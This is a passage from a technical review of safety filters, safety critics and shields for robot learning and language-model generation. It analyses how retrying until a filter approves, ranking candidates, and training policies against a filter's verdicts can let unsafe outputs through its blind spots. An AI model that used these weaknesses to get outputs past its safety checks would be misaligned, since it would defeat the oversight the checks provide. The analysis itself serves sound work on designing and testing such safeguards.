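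### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating the danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to reduce false passes by training the critic to overestimate risk. The usual training fits each estimate to what happened next. They add a term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The changes cancel out where the two sets of actions coincide. An action gets a high risk estimate if the policy now tends to choose it but the robot has rarely tried it.

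The threshold changes during training. If χ is the failure rate that the designer allows, the threshold is

(1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round of training)

With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. The discount is much weaker than in SQRL, so a failure that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead still scores 0.0066, far above the threshold. An exact critic would therefore reject an action that made failure certain at any point in a 500-step episode. But a neural network would have to be accurate to a few parts in ten thousand to apply the threshold properly.

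If the robot failed in more than 3% of episodes in the previous round, the threshold is negative, and no probability is low enough to pass. The formal algorithm would then redraw forever, but the implementation returns the least risky of its 100 draws.

#### Why the choice among approved actions matters

Even when some actions pass, the formal algorithm executes the first one that does, while the implementation executes the one the critic scores as least risky. If the critic mistakenly gives a few unsafe actions the lowest risk scores of all, the implementation executes one whenever it appears among the 100 draws. In the previous section's example, where such outputs made up 1% of draws, ranking raised the share of selected outputs that were unsafe from 2.5% to 63%.

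Choosing the lowest-scoring action is safer if the critic's mistakes are near the threshold, because that action's score is usually far from it. But it may make the robot too cautious, because the choice doesn't take progress on the task into account.

The reported results come from the implementation, so they are evidence for choosing the least risky of 100 actions but don't show how well the formal algorithm would work.

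#### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of the policy after each training update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk. The update may change the policy by a KL divergence of at most δ, and ε is the largest difference in any state between the average risk of the new policy's actions and the risk under the old policy.

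The proof assumes that each update solves its optimisation problem within these limits and that every executed action scores below the threshold. The second assumption fails whenever none of the 100 sampled actions passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the program breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

The robot's behaviour also doesn't match the policy. The proof uses the old policy's failure rate, but the program measures the failure rate of the filtered actions. In the experiments, δ was 0.01, so each update could change the policy only slightly, but choosing the lowest-scoring of 100 draws shifts the distribution of actions by a KL divergence of up to 3.6, according to the best-of-N formula in the previous section.

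The bound is also too loose to be useful at the settings used in the experiments. The researchers can guarantee only that ε is at most 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that makes the last term about 2,800, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Overestimating the danger lowers the total by at most about 200, because the critic caps its risk estimates at 1. ε would have to be at most about 0.00002 for the last term to add no more than three percentage points. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe.

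#### Fewer failures, but not none

The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the bound is. In simulated tasks such as avoiding traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. The robots learned their tasks about as well as with the earlier methods, or better. Each result is an average of four training runs.

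Resampling may account for only part of this reduction. The method also penalises the policy during training for choosing actions that the critic scores as risky, and the researchers did not test the method without resampling. One comparison method, which used a safety critic without the deliberate overestimation, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

Quite a few failures remained even with χ set to 0. This setting keeps the threshold at or below zero, so the robot in effect always chooses the lowest-scoring action. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. A critic that learns from failures cannot prevent the first ones unless the robot has recorded data or a practice task to learn from.

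### FOCAL: more candidates and a fallible critic

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that avoids trial and error by learning only from recorded data. The paper tests it on 26 simulated tasks that involve walking, flying and driving. One critic estimates how much reward an action will bring, and a second, the hazard critic, estimates the worst constraint violation that will follow if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. The hazard critic approves an action if its estimate is zero or below. To make false passes less likely, FOCAL trains two copies of the hazard critic and uses the more pessimistic estimate.

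At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions. Under the best-approved rule, the robot executes the approved action with the highest estimated reward. The proposals vary widely in states that the hazard critic scores as safe and stay close to typical actions in states near a violation.

This adjustment improved safety even though the filter and the number of candidates stayed the same. In a driving task called CarGoal1, the average cost was between 1.36 and 1.63 with three fixed amounts of variation and 0.80 with the adjustable one. The benchmark allows a cost of up to 1. Reducing the variation everywhere did not achieve the same result, so the benefit came from matching the variation to the state.

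Keswani and colleagues also varied the number of candidates on five tasks. The table shows the two on which any violations occurred.

| Candidates (N) | Hopper, cost | Hopper, reward | Walker2d, cost | Walker2d, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Both are walking robots that incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. For Hopper, sampling 16 candidates removed the violations and also increased the reward, so a single proposal must often have been both unsafe and low in reward. On the other three tasks, the cost was zero at every N.

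On all five tasks, the reward fell slightly when N rose from 16 to 64. This could be noise, but it fits the pattern in the previous section, where a larger batch made it more likely that a candidate overrated by the ranking score would be chosen. The cost did not rise on any task, but these tasks may have been too easy to reveal the danger. Keswani and colleagues did not vary N on the tasks where they found the hazard critic approving unsafe actions.

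#### How often the critic approved an action before a violation

To test the hazard critic, Keswani and colleagues recorded every executed action and whether the critic had approved it. They labelled a step unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. Two of the five tasks had no violations, and the table shows the other three.

| Task | Unsafe steps with an approved action | Safe steps with a rejected action | Approved steps followed by a violation |
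|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% |

The first column looks like a false-pass rate, but it mixes the critic's errors with what the policy did later. Suppose an episode has a violation at step 250. The hazard critic correctly approves the first 239 actions, wrongly approves the 240th, and then rejects the last ten, when nothing can prevent the violation. All 250 steps count as unsafe and the critic approved 240 of them, so the measured rate is 96% even though the critic made only one mistake.

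The label can also miss the critic's mistakes. If the critic approves a dangerous action and the robot happens to recover, the step counts as safe. A better test would reset a simulator to each recorded state, execute the approved action and then hand control to the best available safe controller. If even that controller couldn't avoid a violation, the approval was a mistake.

The figures cover only executed actions, and ranking by reward may have made unsafe shortcuts more common among these, so the figures don't give the false-pass rate for the policy's raw proposals. But the errors among executed actions are more useful for predicting accidents.

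The table implies that between 13% and 26% of steps were unsafe by this label, and that the robot executed a rejected action on roughly 33–44% of all steps. The robot does this only if all 16 candidates fail, so the filter often rejected every candidate on these tasks, including on most of the steps before a violation. The main results list an average cost of 0.00 for CarCircle, which is hard to reconcile with violations following about 16% of its steps, so the accuracy test may have used different runs.

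Even so, FOCAL kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks, as did only one of the seven methods it was compared with. But the limit is five or ten units of cost per episode, depending on the task. On one driving task, FOCAL counted as safe with an average of 4.7 units per episode, or 0.94 of the limit. Keswani and colleagues say the method gives no guarantee for individual states.

### Shields computed from a model of the environment

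A *shield* replaces the learned critic with a calculation. Alshiekh and colleagues start with a precise rule, such as that a water tank must never hold less than one litre, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. They then solve a game between the robot and the environment, and the shield permits an action only if the robot can keep to the rule forever afterwards, whatever the environment does. For the car near the cliff, it would forbid speed 3 with two cells of road left.

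The shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it isn't permitted. It could also act as the filter in a retry loop. If the model is right, no approved action is a false pass, so the risk is zero over 500 steps as well as over one. Every permitted action also leads to a state with at least one permitted action, though the policy might need many samples to propose one.

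This guarantee holds for any policy, however well it has learned its task, as long as the model includes everything the real environment can do. The model can be coarse or include events that never happen, but the shield will then forbid more than it needs to. If the model leaves out a possible event, such as the robot slipping on ice, the guarantee no longer holds.

Models also have to be small enough to compute with. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians. Its model divides positions and speeds into discrete steps, which introduces errors. It also leaves out steering to stay manageable, although a gentle swerve would sometimes avoid a pedestrian better than braking. The shield is probabilistic, meaning it permits a small risk. A shield that ruled out every conceivable collision would make the car too cautious, because a pedestrian could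 always step into the road.

If a filter permits a small risk, that risk can again accumulate over repeated actions. Suppose a robot's chance of falling must not exceed 1%, and a shortcut over a wet floor carries a 1% risk while the dry route carries none. A filter might check only whether the robot could still meet the limit by behaving perfectly after this action. It would approve the shortcut every time, and a robot that took it 100 times would have a 63% chance of falling.

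*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a budget. The shield records how much risk the robot may still take, and it permits an action only if the average budget over the possible next states is no more than the current budget. A state in which the robot has fallen counts as a budget of 1. For the first shortcut, the average is 1% × 1 + 99% × (the budget if the robot stays upright), and it may not exceed the current budget of 1%. The budget if the robot stays upright must therefore be zero, so the robot has to take the dry route from then on.

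#### What is lost when the model is learned

Designers rarely know the exact probabilities, so they estimate them from data. If a robot crosses the wet floor 100 times without falling, the simplest estimate of its risk of falling is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would permit unlimited crossings. But with a true risk of almost 3% per crossing, the robot would still cross safely 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that shields built on such single estimates can violate the safety limit.

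Their own shield estimates a range for each probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, and uses the worst value in that range. In the wet-floor example, with 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the robot would need about 300 crossings without a fall before the shield allowed the shortcut. The ranges narrow as data accumulates, so the shield becomes less restrictive.

If all the ranges contain the true values, the guarantee holds for the whole episode, so the confidence level doesn't fall with each step, unlike the reliability of a critic with independent errors. If a range for some state misses the true value, the shield may make the same mistake every time the robot returns to that state, like a filter with a blind spot. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for shields built from recorded data,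 and notes that they may be more conservative than shields built from the true probabilities.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities and updates the shield while the robot learns, but it assumes that the environment does not change and that the designer already knows every possible state and which states can follow which. Other methods learn the model itself, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that these can provide provable safety only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. For a robot that works from camera images in an unfamiliar kitchen, nobody can yet list the states or guarantee the model's accuracy. A learned critic can still score the robot's actions, but without a comparable guarantee.

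## When no candidate passes

If the filter rejects every candidate up to the retry limit, the program must still choose an action. The candidates may have failed because the robot can no longer avoid a crash, because the policy keeps proposing the same bad action, or because the filter misjudges harmless actions. The best response depends on the cause, but the program can't identify the cause from the filter's scores alone.

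### Three causes of repeated rejection

| Cause | Robot example | Text example |
|---|---|---|
| No safe output exists | A car is too close to a cliff to stop, whatever it does | A tool that can only output translations receives a death threat to translate |
| Safe outputs exist, but the policy doesn't propose one within the limit | Swerving would avoid a pedestrian, but the controller learned on straight roads and only proposes braking | A manipulative prompt makes a chatbot comply on 9,999 draws in 10,000, although a refusal would pass |
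| The filter rejects safe outputs | A robot walks onto a patterned carpet unlike anything in the critic's training data, and every step scores as a likely fall | Redwood's injury filter rejected all 100 continuations of a description of a ginger and honeycomb potion |

A chatbot can usually refuse, so it rarely lacks a safe output. The problem is more common in tools with a fixed type of output and in robots, whose earlier actions limit what they can do now. Keswani and colleagues call a state infeasible if every way of acting from there eventually violates a constraint.

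Filtering finds a safe action only if the candidates include one and the critic approves it. If the critic is exact and the policy gives safe actions nonzero probability, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, but it can do so slowly. If one proposal in 10,000 is safe, the chance that at least one candidate is safe is about 0.16% with 16 candidates and 1% with 100.

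To tell the causes apart, a developer can get a safe output from another source, such as a human writer if the output is text, and submit it to the filter. If the filter approves it, the policy was failing to propose such outputs. If the filter rejects it, the filter is at least part of the problem. If nobody can write a safe output that completes the task, there may not be one.

For a robot, the developer can use the simulator test from the previous section, but start with many actions that the policy would not propose. If any of them avoids failure and the simulator is accurate, a safe option existed. If none does, the state is probably infeasible, although the search may have missed a safe action. People can also label the rejected candidates to check directly whether the filter was blocking safe ones.

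The number of rejections is weaker evidence. If the filter accepts 17% of candidates, 16 rejections in a row still happen about one time in twenty. A run of 100 rejections is about as likely when the filter accepts 3%.

### How retrying can hide the lack of a safe action

Suppose a robot is in a state where every action has a 50% chance of failure. The critic approves an action if it estimates that chance at 30% or less. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

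An action passes only if the critic underestimates its hazard by at least 0.2, or two standard deviations. This happens on about 2.3% of draws. The probability that at least one of 100 draws passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^100 ≈ 0.90

A robot that halts at the first rejection would therefore stop 98% of the time. A robot allowed 100 tries would continue 90% of the time, even though every action available to it has a hazard of at least 0.5. When it continues, the log shows an ordinary approval, with an average estimated hazard of about 0.26. This corresponds to the limiting case b = 1, in which every approved output is a false pass.

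The result holds only if the critic's errors are independent. If the critic makes the same error on every action in that state, all 100 candidates pass or fail together, and retrying leaves the probability at 2.3%. If half of the error's variance is shared by all actions and half is independent, the probability is about 38%. Real critics probably fall in between, because neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions.

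### Executing the least-bad rejected candidate

In both Bharadhwaj et al. and Keswani et al., the robot executes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard when none passes. The winner's curse applies here too, because choosing the lowest estimate favours actions whose danger the critic has underestimated.

Choosing the lowest-scoring candidate can still be useful when none passes. Suppose the candidates' true hazards average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an estimated hazard of about 0.45 and a true hazard of about 0.62. About half of the apparent improvement comes from the critic's errors, but 0.62 is still much better than the average of 0.8 for a random choice.

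Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard works badly when the critic's errors are largest on the most dangerous actions. Suppose half of the 100 candidates are familiar actions with a true hazard of 0.6, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The other half are unfamiliar actions with a true hazard of 0.9, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.25. When no candidate passes the threshold of 0.3, the one with the lowest estimate is unfamiliar almost nine times in ten. As a result, the average true hazard of the chosen action is about 0.86, compared with 0.75 for a random choice.

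Keswani and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where searching all possible actions for the lowest hazard includes actions missing from the data and makes the hazard estimate too low. This risk is smaller at their robot's fallback stage because the robot's proposed actions vary least in states that the critic rates as infeasible. They also train the policy to reduce violations in these states instead of earning reward.

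Neither critic measures how bad a failure would be. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic estimates the probability of failure, and Keswani and colleagues assign every violation the same value, 25. When a crash is certain, an exact critic of either kind would give a slow crash the same score as a fast one at the same moment. Both critics discount the future, so they would rate a later crash as safer. A fallback meant to limit damage needs a critic that also estimates severity.

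Executing the least-bad candidate is still the best choice available when the robot has to act, no tested backup exists, and the critic can rank dangerous actions reasonably well. For example, a car that cannot avoid a collision should still brake. Executing the least-bad candidate makes less sense when the robot could stop instead, because the filter has already rejected that action as too dangerous.

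### Whether the fallback is itself safe

| Fallback | When it is safe | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated hazard | The critic ranks the candidates well and the best one is good enough | The robot executes an action that the critic underestimated |
| No action | The situation stays safe without further commands | A walking robot falls over, or a car keeps rolling |
| Learned backup policy | Its training covered situations like this one | It fails in the same unfamiliar situations as the critic |
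| Stop manoeuvre | There is enough time and space to complete it | A car stops on a railway crossing |
| Refusal | The user can wait or find help elsewhere | Someone who has taken an overdose gets no advice |

Sending no command differs from a stop manoeuvre, a planned sequence of actions that brings the robot to rest. A car at speed needs to brake, and a drone needs to land. The manoeuvre also has to begin early enough, as in the earlier example of a car near a cliff.

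A filter can keep a fallback manoeuvre available by approving an action only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. As with a shield, every approved action then leaves the robot a safe option for when no candidate passes. But if the filter wrongly approves an action, the robot can end up in a state where the fallback no longer works.

*CoCoNav* (2026), a controller for robots moving through crowds, has a similar structure. It plans a path several steps ahead, checks it, and switches to a certified fallback policy if the check fails. The robot executes only the first command before planning again. Under the conditions the certificate covers, the average rate of violation-free steps is at least a level the designer chooses. This average permits some violations, and the controller can only account for pedestrians it is tracking.

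#### Learned backup and recovery policies

A recovery policy is a second controller that takes over when the robot is in danger and tries to return it to a safe state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe an earlier example, Leave No Trace, which trains one policy for the task and another that resets the robot when its state becomes unsafe.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned backup policy on a four-legged robot playing a touchdown game. The robot tried to reach a line or to keep its opponent from reaching one. It lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filter first searched for an approved action close to the one the policy had proposed. If it found none, the backup policy took over. The backup had trained against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail.

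The complete system avoided violations in 90% of simulated games in which both robots had the same task, and in 88% of games with an attacker and a defender. On a real robot facing a human opponent, it did so in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These figures combine the mistakes of the filter, the policy and the backup, so they don't measure the backup's own failure rate. They do show that a backup does not guarantee safety, at least against an opponent that exploits weaknesses.

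The critic and the backup learned together in the same simulator. If the critic rejects every candidate because the floor is unlike anything in its training, the backup hasn't trained on a similar floor either. A simple stop manoeuvre that engineers have tested separately may then be more reliable than the backup.

The same experiments show that a fallback can avoid violations and still fail at its task. A robot trained with another method, constrained policy optimisation, had no violations in ten trials as defender, but it never stopped the human from scoring. Wu and colleagues describe it as moving passively across the field. The same method produced a violation in all ten trials as attacker, so passivity was safe only when the robot did not have to get past anyone.

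#### Refusals

Developers can write a refusal in advance and have people check it, so unlike the other fallbacks, it doesn't depend on another draw from the policy or another judgement by the filter. The remaining risk comes from withholding an answer, which is harmless when someone wants a story but can be dangerous when someone asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. For prompts about poisoning, a better fallback would give the number of a poison centre.

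An AI agent that halts halfway through a job can also do damage. If it has deleted the old copy of a database and the filter then blocks every command that would write the new one, stopping leaves the user with neither copy. As with the stop manoeuvre, the check for a safe way to stop should come before the deletion.

### Freezing in crowds

Roboticists have studied a version of this problem, called the *freezing-robot problem*, for years. In a dense crowd, every path forward may carry some predicted risk of a collision, so a cautious robot stands still.

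Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested several controllers in a simulated three-metre square arena, including Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). ORCA calculates the velocities that would avoid a collision if everyone shared the work of avoiding each other. In dense crowds, there may be no such velocity. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, the share of episodes in which ORCA reached its goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and it froze more often.

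The researchers also trained a policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians, using rewards designed to discourage freezing and getting too close to people. Its success rate fell only from 96.2% to 86.4% over the same range, and it was stationary or nearly stationary less than 1% of the time. ORCA also had the advantage of receiving every pedestrian's exact position and velocity.

The comparison suggests that some of ORCA's failures happened when a safe route existed. An empty set of permitted velocities shows only that no velocity is safe under the controller's assumptions about how people will move. A filter that relies on similar assumptions can reject safe actions even if its calculations are correct.

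But the learned policy also sometimes hit pedestrians instead of freezing. With 21 pedestrians, it reached the goal in more than 99% of episodes, but in only 86.4% without a collision, so it hit someone in roughly one in eight. Whether that is better than freezing depends on the robot's speed and weight, and on what it blocks when it stands still. In a hospital corridor, for example, a stationary robot could delay a patient on the way to surgery.

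A robot that never moves would score perfectly on collision rate alone if nobody bumped into it. *HiCrowd* (2026) therefore reports the percentage of time steps at zero velocity separately from collisions and episodes that run out of time.

### Deadlock under a safety filter

A robot can also get stuck while every command passes. Many robots use a *control barrier function*, a formula that marks out the safe states, and a filter that changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot in those states. Suppose the robot's goal is directly behind a round pillar. The controller commands it to drive straight ahead, and the filter removes the forward motion to avoid a collision, so the robot stops. At the next step it is in the same place, so the controller gives the same command and the filter stops it again.

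*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that a safety filter based on control barrier functions can guarantee safety without guaranteeing that the robot reaches its goal. The paper derives conditions under which unwanted resting points exist, where the robot can stop before reaching the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same movements indefinitely.

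In a long experiment with several vehicles, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlock with every barrier-function method it tested. To break the deadlock, a separate rule commanded two vehicles to turn for 100 time steps, or one second, after they had kept similar headings for 100 steps. The turning commands still went through the safety filter, so the rule could not cause a collision that the filter would have prevented, but it also could not free a vehicle if the filter blocked every turn.

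Redrawing may get a robot out of some deadlocks, because a random proposal can move it sideways past an obstacle. But redrawing can also leave the robot stuck. If the filter rejects every useful movement and approves only tiny ones, the robot gets an approved action at each step but never reaches its goal. Counting rejected batches wouldn't detect this, so the program also needs to measure progress.

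### Dead ends in text

A system that filters text as the model writes can approve an opening that has no acceptable continuation, or none that the model is likely to write. For example, it might approve "The poisons that are hardest to detect are", which contains no dangerous information yet. If the filter then rejects every likely next word, resampling that word doesn't help, because the problem is in the words already approved.

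*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a *process verifier*, which judges unfinished text. An ideal process verifier approves an opening only if some acceptable completion exists, but the policy may still give the acceptable completions almost no probability.

#### What checking each token saves

An ideal process verifier can greatly reduce the number of tokens a model must generate. Suppose a model writes zeros and ones at random, and the only acceptable text is a row of D zeros. If the system checks only complete texts, it needs 2^D texts on average, or D × 2^D tokens. If it checks and redraws one token at a time, it needs an average of two draws per position, or 2D tokens. For D = 20, that is 40 tokens instead of about 21 million.

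Botta and colleagues also prove that, without a process verifier, some tasks require a very large number of calls to the model, whatever method the system uses. In their example, an acceptable text has an even number of ones, but the model always makes the number odd unless the text begins with one secret opening of D − 1 digits. The system can only find out whether an opening is right by trying all of it. They state that this takes at least 2^(D−1) calls on average. Trying the openings in random order takes about half that many, so their figure is too high by a factor of about two, but the number of calls still doubles with every extra digit.

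Checking each token, like blocking forbidden words, changes how often each acceptable text appears, even with an ideal verifier. If the model writes three random binary digits and the only forbidden text is 111, then 110 appears 25% of the time and each of the other six texts 12.5%, because every text that starts with 11 has to end in 0. The method therefore favours texts that match the forbidden one until the last step.

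#### Erasing several tokens at once

These results assume a perfect verifier. They also do not cover backtracking, the method that Botta and colleagues tested for use with a learned verifier. Backtracking has two settings, Q and B. Q is the maximum number of times the program can backtrack, and B is the number of tokens it erases each time.

```
while the text is unfinished:
    draw the next token and add it to the text
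    if backtracks remain and the verifier rejects the text so far:
        erase the last B tokens
        subtract 1 from the number of backtracks remaining
        write B tokens, choosing the most likely one each time
```

Once the program has used all Q backtracks, the model writes the rest of the text without checks. That may be acceptable for a puzzle, but a safety system would need to stop or refuse instead.

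In the first experiment, a small language model learned to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets. The researchers collected partial sequences on which it was about to make a mistake. Without backtracking, the model completed 33% of them correctly. Going back one token once raised this to 37%, and going back eight tokens raised it to 79%, because the problem had usually started well before the visible error.

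A learned verifier then decided when to backtrack. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, accuracy on the same openings rose to 92%. This figure is probably too high, because the verifier's training data came from the same mistakes. On 10,000 new prompts, up to four backtracks of four tokens each reduced errors from 240 to 179.

That improvement depended on replacing the erased tokens with the model's most likely choices. When the program drew the replacements at random as usual, it made 246 errors, no better than without backtracking. In this test, backtracking helped only when it replaced the erased text with something more typical of the model.

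Botta and colleagues examined 225 of the remaining errors, and in every case the program had already used all its backtracks. Allowing more backtracks might have corrected some of them.

The second experiment used CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, to write test cases for a simple Python function. Backtracking raised the share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%, while the model generated about 3% more tokens. The improvement is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%.

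The researchers then replaced the learned verifier with an exact, rule-based one, and the result was almost the same, at 71.9%. Allowing ten backtracks instead of four did not help with either verifier. The researchers suspect the model itself was the limit, which corresponds to a policy that fails to propose good outputs. Developers can use the same swap to diagnose other systems if they have an exact check for at least some prompts.

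#### Backtracking at random

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the verifier's score is only an estimate of the chance that the finished text will pass. Small errors can build up. Suppose a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, *c* is forbidden, and the verifier's score is 10% too high whenever the text so far ends in *a*. The chance of an *a* at each position is then 52.4% instead of 50%. A 400-letter text contains about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200, a shift of roughly one standard deviation.

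A verifier may also detect a mistake only after the model has written the next token. A system that only adds tokens can't go back and remove the mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, can either add a token or remove the last one at each step. The chance of adding a given token depends on its probability under the model and the verifier's score for the longer text, while the chance of removing the last token depends on the score for the current text. If every continuation scores zero, the only possible move is to remove the last token.

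If every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the check on the finished text is exact, the distribution of finished texts approaches the one that unlimited retrying would produce. The number of steps needed to produce a finished text grows roughly with the cube of its length, whereas discarding complete texts and retrying can take exponentially many steps.

In a test similar to the CodeLlama experiment, a small Qwen model wrote test cases. Their lengths matched the ideal distribution better with VGB than with checking each token in turn. The error was 70 (standard error 8) with VGB and 92 (standard error 7) with token-by-token checking. Rohatgi and colleagues say these benefits largely require extra computation.

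Assuming an exact final check is reasonable for bracket matching and simple code, but not for a learned safety filter. With such a filter as the final check, VGB can correct errors in the scores for unfinished text but not the filter's own errors on finished text.

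## How the policy and the filter shape each other

The harm a filter's mistakes cause depends on the policy it is paired with. Developers often build the two from related data, which can give the filter blind spots. They sometimes train the policy on the filter's verdicts, and this can lead the policy into blind spots it would otherwise rarely have reached.

### Actions the critic has rarely seen

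Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, used a robot arm that must pick up a bag without spilling its contents. The arm's only input is camera images, so its safety critic scores a compressed ("latent") description of the scene. The critic trains in a learned simulation alongside a cautious policy whose only goal is to avoid spills, and it learns only from the actions this policy tries.

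The cautious policy may never grasp the bag. But once the robot is in use, the critic has to score the actions of the task policy, which does grasp the bag and might drag it along the table. The critic's training data contains few such actions, so its scores are least reliable for the actions that most need filtering. Testing the critic on the cautious policy's actions would not reveal this problem. Resampling doesn't solve it either, because every new candidate comes from the same task policy and is likely to be just as poorly covered by the training data.

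Nakamura and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on actions from both policies. People had labelled each image as a failure or not, and a critic trained on such labels can give nearly the same high score to every action until just before a spill. Ranking approved actions by such a score is close to choosing at random. The researchers therefore also used the same labels to train a smoother measure of failure for the critic to learn from. They prove that the steepness of the critic's score is at most a constant multiple of the measure's steepness, so smoothing the measure limits how sharply the score can change.

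With both changes, the arm completed its task safely in 80% of trials. With an earlier type of filter, which hands control to the cautious policy whenever the task policy's action looks unsafe, it did so in 38%. The new filter also corrects actions gradually instead of switching policies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better coverage.

Too little training data from a cautious policy can also reduce safety. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a safety critic on a task policy's actions and on some episodes in which a backup policy took control. The critic's training targets depend on how well the backup could avoid harm from the next state, so the critic must also score the backup's actions accurately. When they left out the backup's episodes, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% in a simple simulated task and from 100% to 98% in a driving task.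 These figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely in the first task.

### Errors that the policy and the filter share

A filter can also miss a policy's mistake because both learned it from their training data. Suppose the web text used to train both a chatbot and its filter often gives a dangerously wrong dose for a drug. When someone asks about the drug, 90% of the chatbot's sampled answers give that dose. The filter approves 95% of these answers but only half of the correct ones, because the correct ones contradict what it learned.

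Without a filter, the user gets a dangerous answer 90% of the time. Blocking rejected answers lowers this to 85.5%, but retrying without limit until the filter approves one raises it to 94.5%, because the filter approves dangerous answers more often than safe ones. This can easily happen when the policy and the filter share a false belief, but it would rarely happen if their errors were independent.

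Researchers have measured overlapping errors mostly in models that judge answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers used to train language models. One of those studies found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only as much information as about two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the standard formula would put that correlation at about 0.44. The study did not compare policies with their filters, but the errors of a policy and a filter built from similar models could plausibly overlap as much.

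Another study in the survey looked at errors in judging eight answers to the same question. The errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together. Part of this correlation may reflect how hard each question is. Whatever the cause, after one mistaken verdict on a prompt, a retry loop is more likely to get another on the next draw.

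A filter's error rate can also change when developers replace the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, approved 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from stronger ones. A false-pass rate measured with the old policy may therefore be far too low for the new one.

### Training a policy to avoid the threshold

Developers can train a policy on the filter's verdicts so that the filter rejects fewer of its outputs. Ball and Haupt argue against training only to lower the chance of rejection, because this pushes outputs towards the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, trains the policy to produce outputs that the filter scores as either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

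#### The argument

In their model the score t rises with risk, and the system blocks outputs that score at or above τ. The theorem has three premises:

1. The higher an output's score, the less valuable it is to show, or at best equally valuable.
2. The higher the score, the more valuable it is to block the output, or at least equally valuable.
3. At the threshold, showing and blocking are equally valuable.

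The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold τ. If an output scores below τ, the first premise implies that showing it is worth at least as much as showing an output at τ. The second and third premises imply that blocking it is worth no more than showing an output at τ. The system therefore does best to show it, and gains at least the value at the threshold. A symmetric argument covers outputs above τ.

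Ball and Haupt derive the second premise from three conditions. An output with a higher score must be at least as likely to be unsafe as one with a lower score. Blocking an unsafe output must be worth at least as much as blocking a safe one. Among outputs that are equally safe in reality, a higher score must not make blocking less valuable. Similar conditions support the first premise.

The theorem allows ties, which affects how to use it. Suppose showing a safe output is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and any refusal is worth 0. If the score t equals the probability that the output is unsafe, the expected value is 1 − 2t up to a threshold of 0.5 and 0 above it. Moving away from the threshold then increases the value only on the safe side, and a clearly unsafe output is worth no more than a borderline one.

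The conditions also describe a fixed policy. Training the policy changes which outputs receive a given score, so outputs scoring 0.1 might be unsafe 10% of the time before training and much more often afterwards. In the filter's blind spots, the first condition fails even before this training, because unsafe outputs there get low scores.

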